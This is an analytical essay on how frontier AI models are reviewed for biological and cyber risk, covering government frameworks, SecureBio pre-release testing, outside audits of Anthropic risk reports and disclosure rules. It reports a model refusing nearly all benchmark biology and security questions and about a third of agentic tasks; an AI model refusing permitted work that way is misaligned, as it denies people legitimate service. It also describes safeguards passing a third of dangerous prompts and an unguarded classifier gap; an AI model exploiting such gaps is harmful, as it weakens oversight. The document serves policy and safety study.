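Agencies wrote the framework for these reviews over the summer, and the White House decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only the companies that may take part will know the details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the draft covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, but most reports say the reviews are about hacking. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes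 the covered models as those with leading cybersecurity capabilities.

The framework leaves out open models. That would be a serious omission for biology, because a review before release is the last chance to decide against publishing the weights.

Voluntary reviews can be hard for developers to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company released the model to a small group of partners first, on 26 June, because the government asked it to. Two weeks earlier, according to mattsbiodefense, government action had taken Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. That gave any developer that saw it a strong reason to agree to government requests. But informal pressure is unpredictable, and it provides no public standard for judging whether a model passed.

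The simplest improvement would be to add biology to the framework. CAISI already has agreements that cover biology, and a 30-day period is longer than outside biology testers usually get.

### What private reviewers can do

SecureBio had one week, from 2 to 9 April, to test GPT-5.5 before its release, less than half the time it later had with GPT-6.2 Astra. For each test, it asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the final product and another without safety filters or refusal training.

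Results with and without safeguards can differ greatly. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version without safeguards set a new record on a task about evading DNA screening, while the safeguarded version refused the task. With OpenAI's external filters off, the launch candidate also scored 68% on a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. When SecureBio tested the safeguards with *BioTIER* after the limited release, the system refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. Readers need both sets of results, because either alone would hide that the model is very capable or that its safeguards let through about a third of openly dangerous questions.

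Checking a developer's argument takes more than testing the model, because much of the evidence for a claim such as "this model does not cross CB-2" is in unpublished transcripts, expert ratings and internal discussions. SecureBio had access to unpublished evidence when it assessed a recent Anthropic risk report. *Review of the CB risk determination*, the outside critique of Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1, recommends this kind of assessment as the minimum for major releases, in which the reviewer sees all the non-public data behind the decision, gets answers to follow-up questions and publishes its own conclusion.

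Reviewers who get this access sometimes disagree with the company. METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger of AI automating research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR, which had seen additional unpublished material, found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion, and published its finding. Outside review was useful here because someone who read only the public report would have had a much harder time making that judgement. The finding doesn't show that the report's biological sections had the same weakness.

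Under Anthropic's policy since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic. The Next Web reports that the trust hadn't requested a review by mid-August. The trust's power to approve reviewers matters even if it rarely requests a review, because a company that chooses its own reviewer might pick a sympathetic one.

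### When safeguards block the testers

Independent groups without a special arrangement have to test the public product. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the benchmarking company Vals AI tested Claude Fable 5, the system refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.18% when the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable refused. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and fell from second place to 94th.

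Neither figure measures what Fable 5 itself knows about science. Okonkwo and colleagues had the same problem with medical questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the system refused about 35% of tasks and sometimes changed models halfway through.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have required it to hand over test questions that it needs to keep secret.

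The article argues that testing the model without its classifiers wouldn't settle the matter, because the public can't use that version. That is a fair point for a customer deciding what to buy, but testers assessing weapons risk need the version without classifiers. Only the developer can supply it, so only groups the developer invites can measure the model's dangerous abilities.

### Secrecy and audit

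There are good reasons not to publish every detail of these tests. Publishing a transcript in which a model gives dangerous advice spreads that advice. A list of the prompts that got past a classifier would help attackers, and even a detailed breakdown of results by topic could help someone choose a model for a particular misuse. Published questions also tend to end up in training data, which makes the test invalid.

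The case for audits is that the same secrecy can hide mistakes and weak evidence. If a company removes a page from its report, readers can't tell whether the page was hazardous or embarrassing. The Next Web describes an unusual step Anthropic took in its August report. It had Claude Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal documents, then published the model's criticisms. One was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that it could have described in general terms. The incident was about the model's alignment, not weapons, and a company's own model is not an independent auditor. Still, Anthropic called the criticisms fair, which suggests that even a relatively open developer sometimes withholds more than it needs to.

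Most of this conflict goes away if reviewers see more than the public does. The public needs the verdict, the scores, the human comparison and an honest account of how hard the testers tried, but not the prompts or the answers. Reviewers need all of this material, including the prompts and answers. CSIS recommends roughly this division, with enough disclosure about methods and limitations for an audit but no instructions that would enable misuse.

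SecureBio has written rules for its side of such an arrangement. Developers read its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't have a result removed just because it makes the model look bad. SecureBio itself withholds hazardous material, sometimes after consulting academics and governments, and tells readers whether the missing parts affect its conclusions. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, although companies pay the running costs of some tests.

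Under SB 53, a developer can redact a published document to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. In Europe, the AI Office gets the full report. Much of the evidence on nuclear weapons is classified, so reviewers would have to be government staff with clearances, like those who helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier.

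Under compulsory review, developers would no longer choose their reviewers. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed mandatory testing with external evaluators and published summaries, with biological weapons among the priorities. A large developer can afford such testing more easily than a small one, so lawmakers should be a little wary of the proposal, but a rule limited to the most capable models would affect few small companies.

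Even a compulsory review would miss problems that the developer doesn't know about. Anthropic's February risk report left out the contractor platforms where the biology classifiers weren't running, because nobody had thought of them as a risk. The company has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed then from very low to low. A reviewer who read every document behind the report could easily have missed the gap, but a tester with an ordinary contractor's login could have found it in an afternoon by trying a few prompts that should have triggered the classifier.
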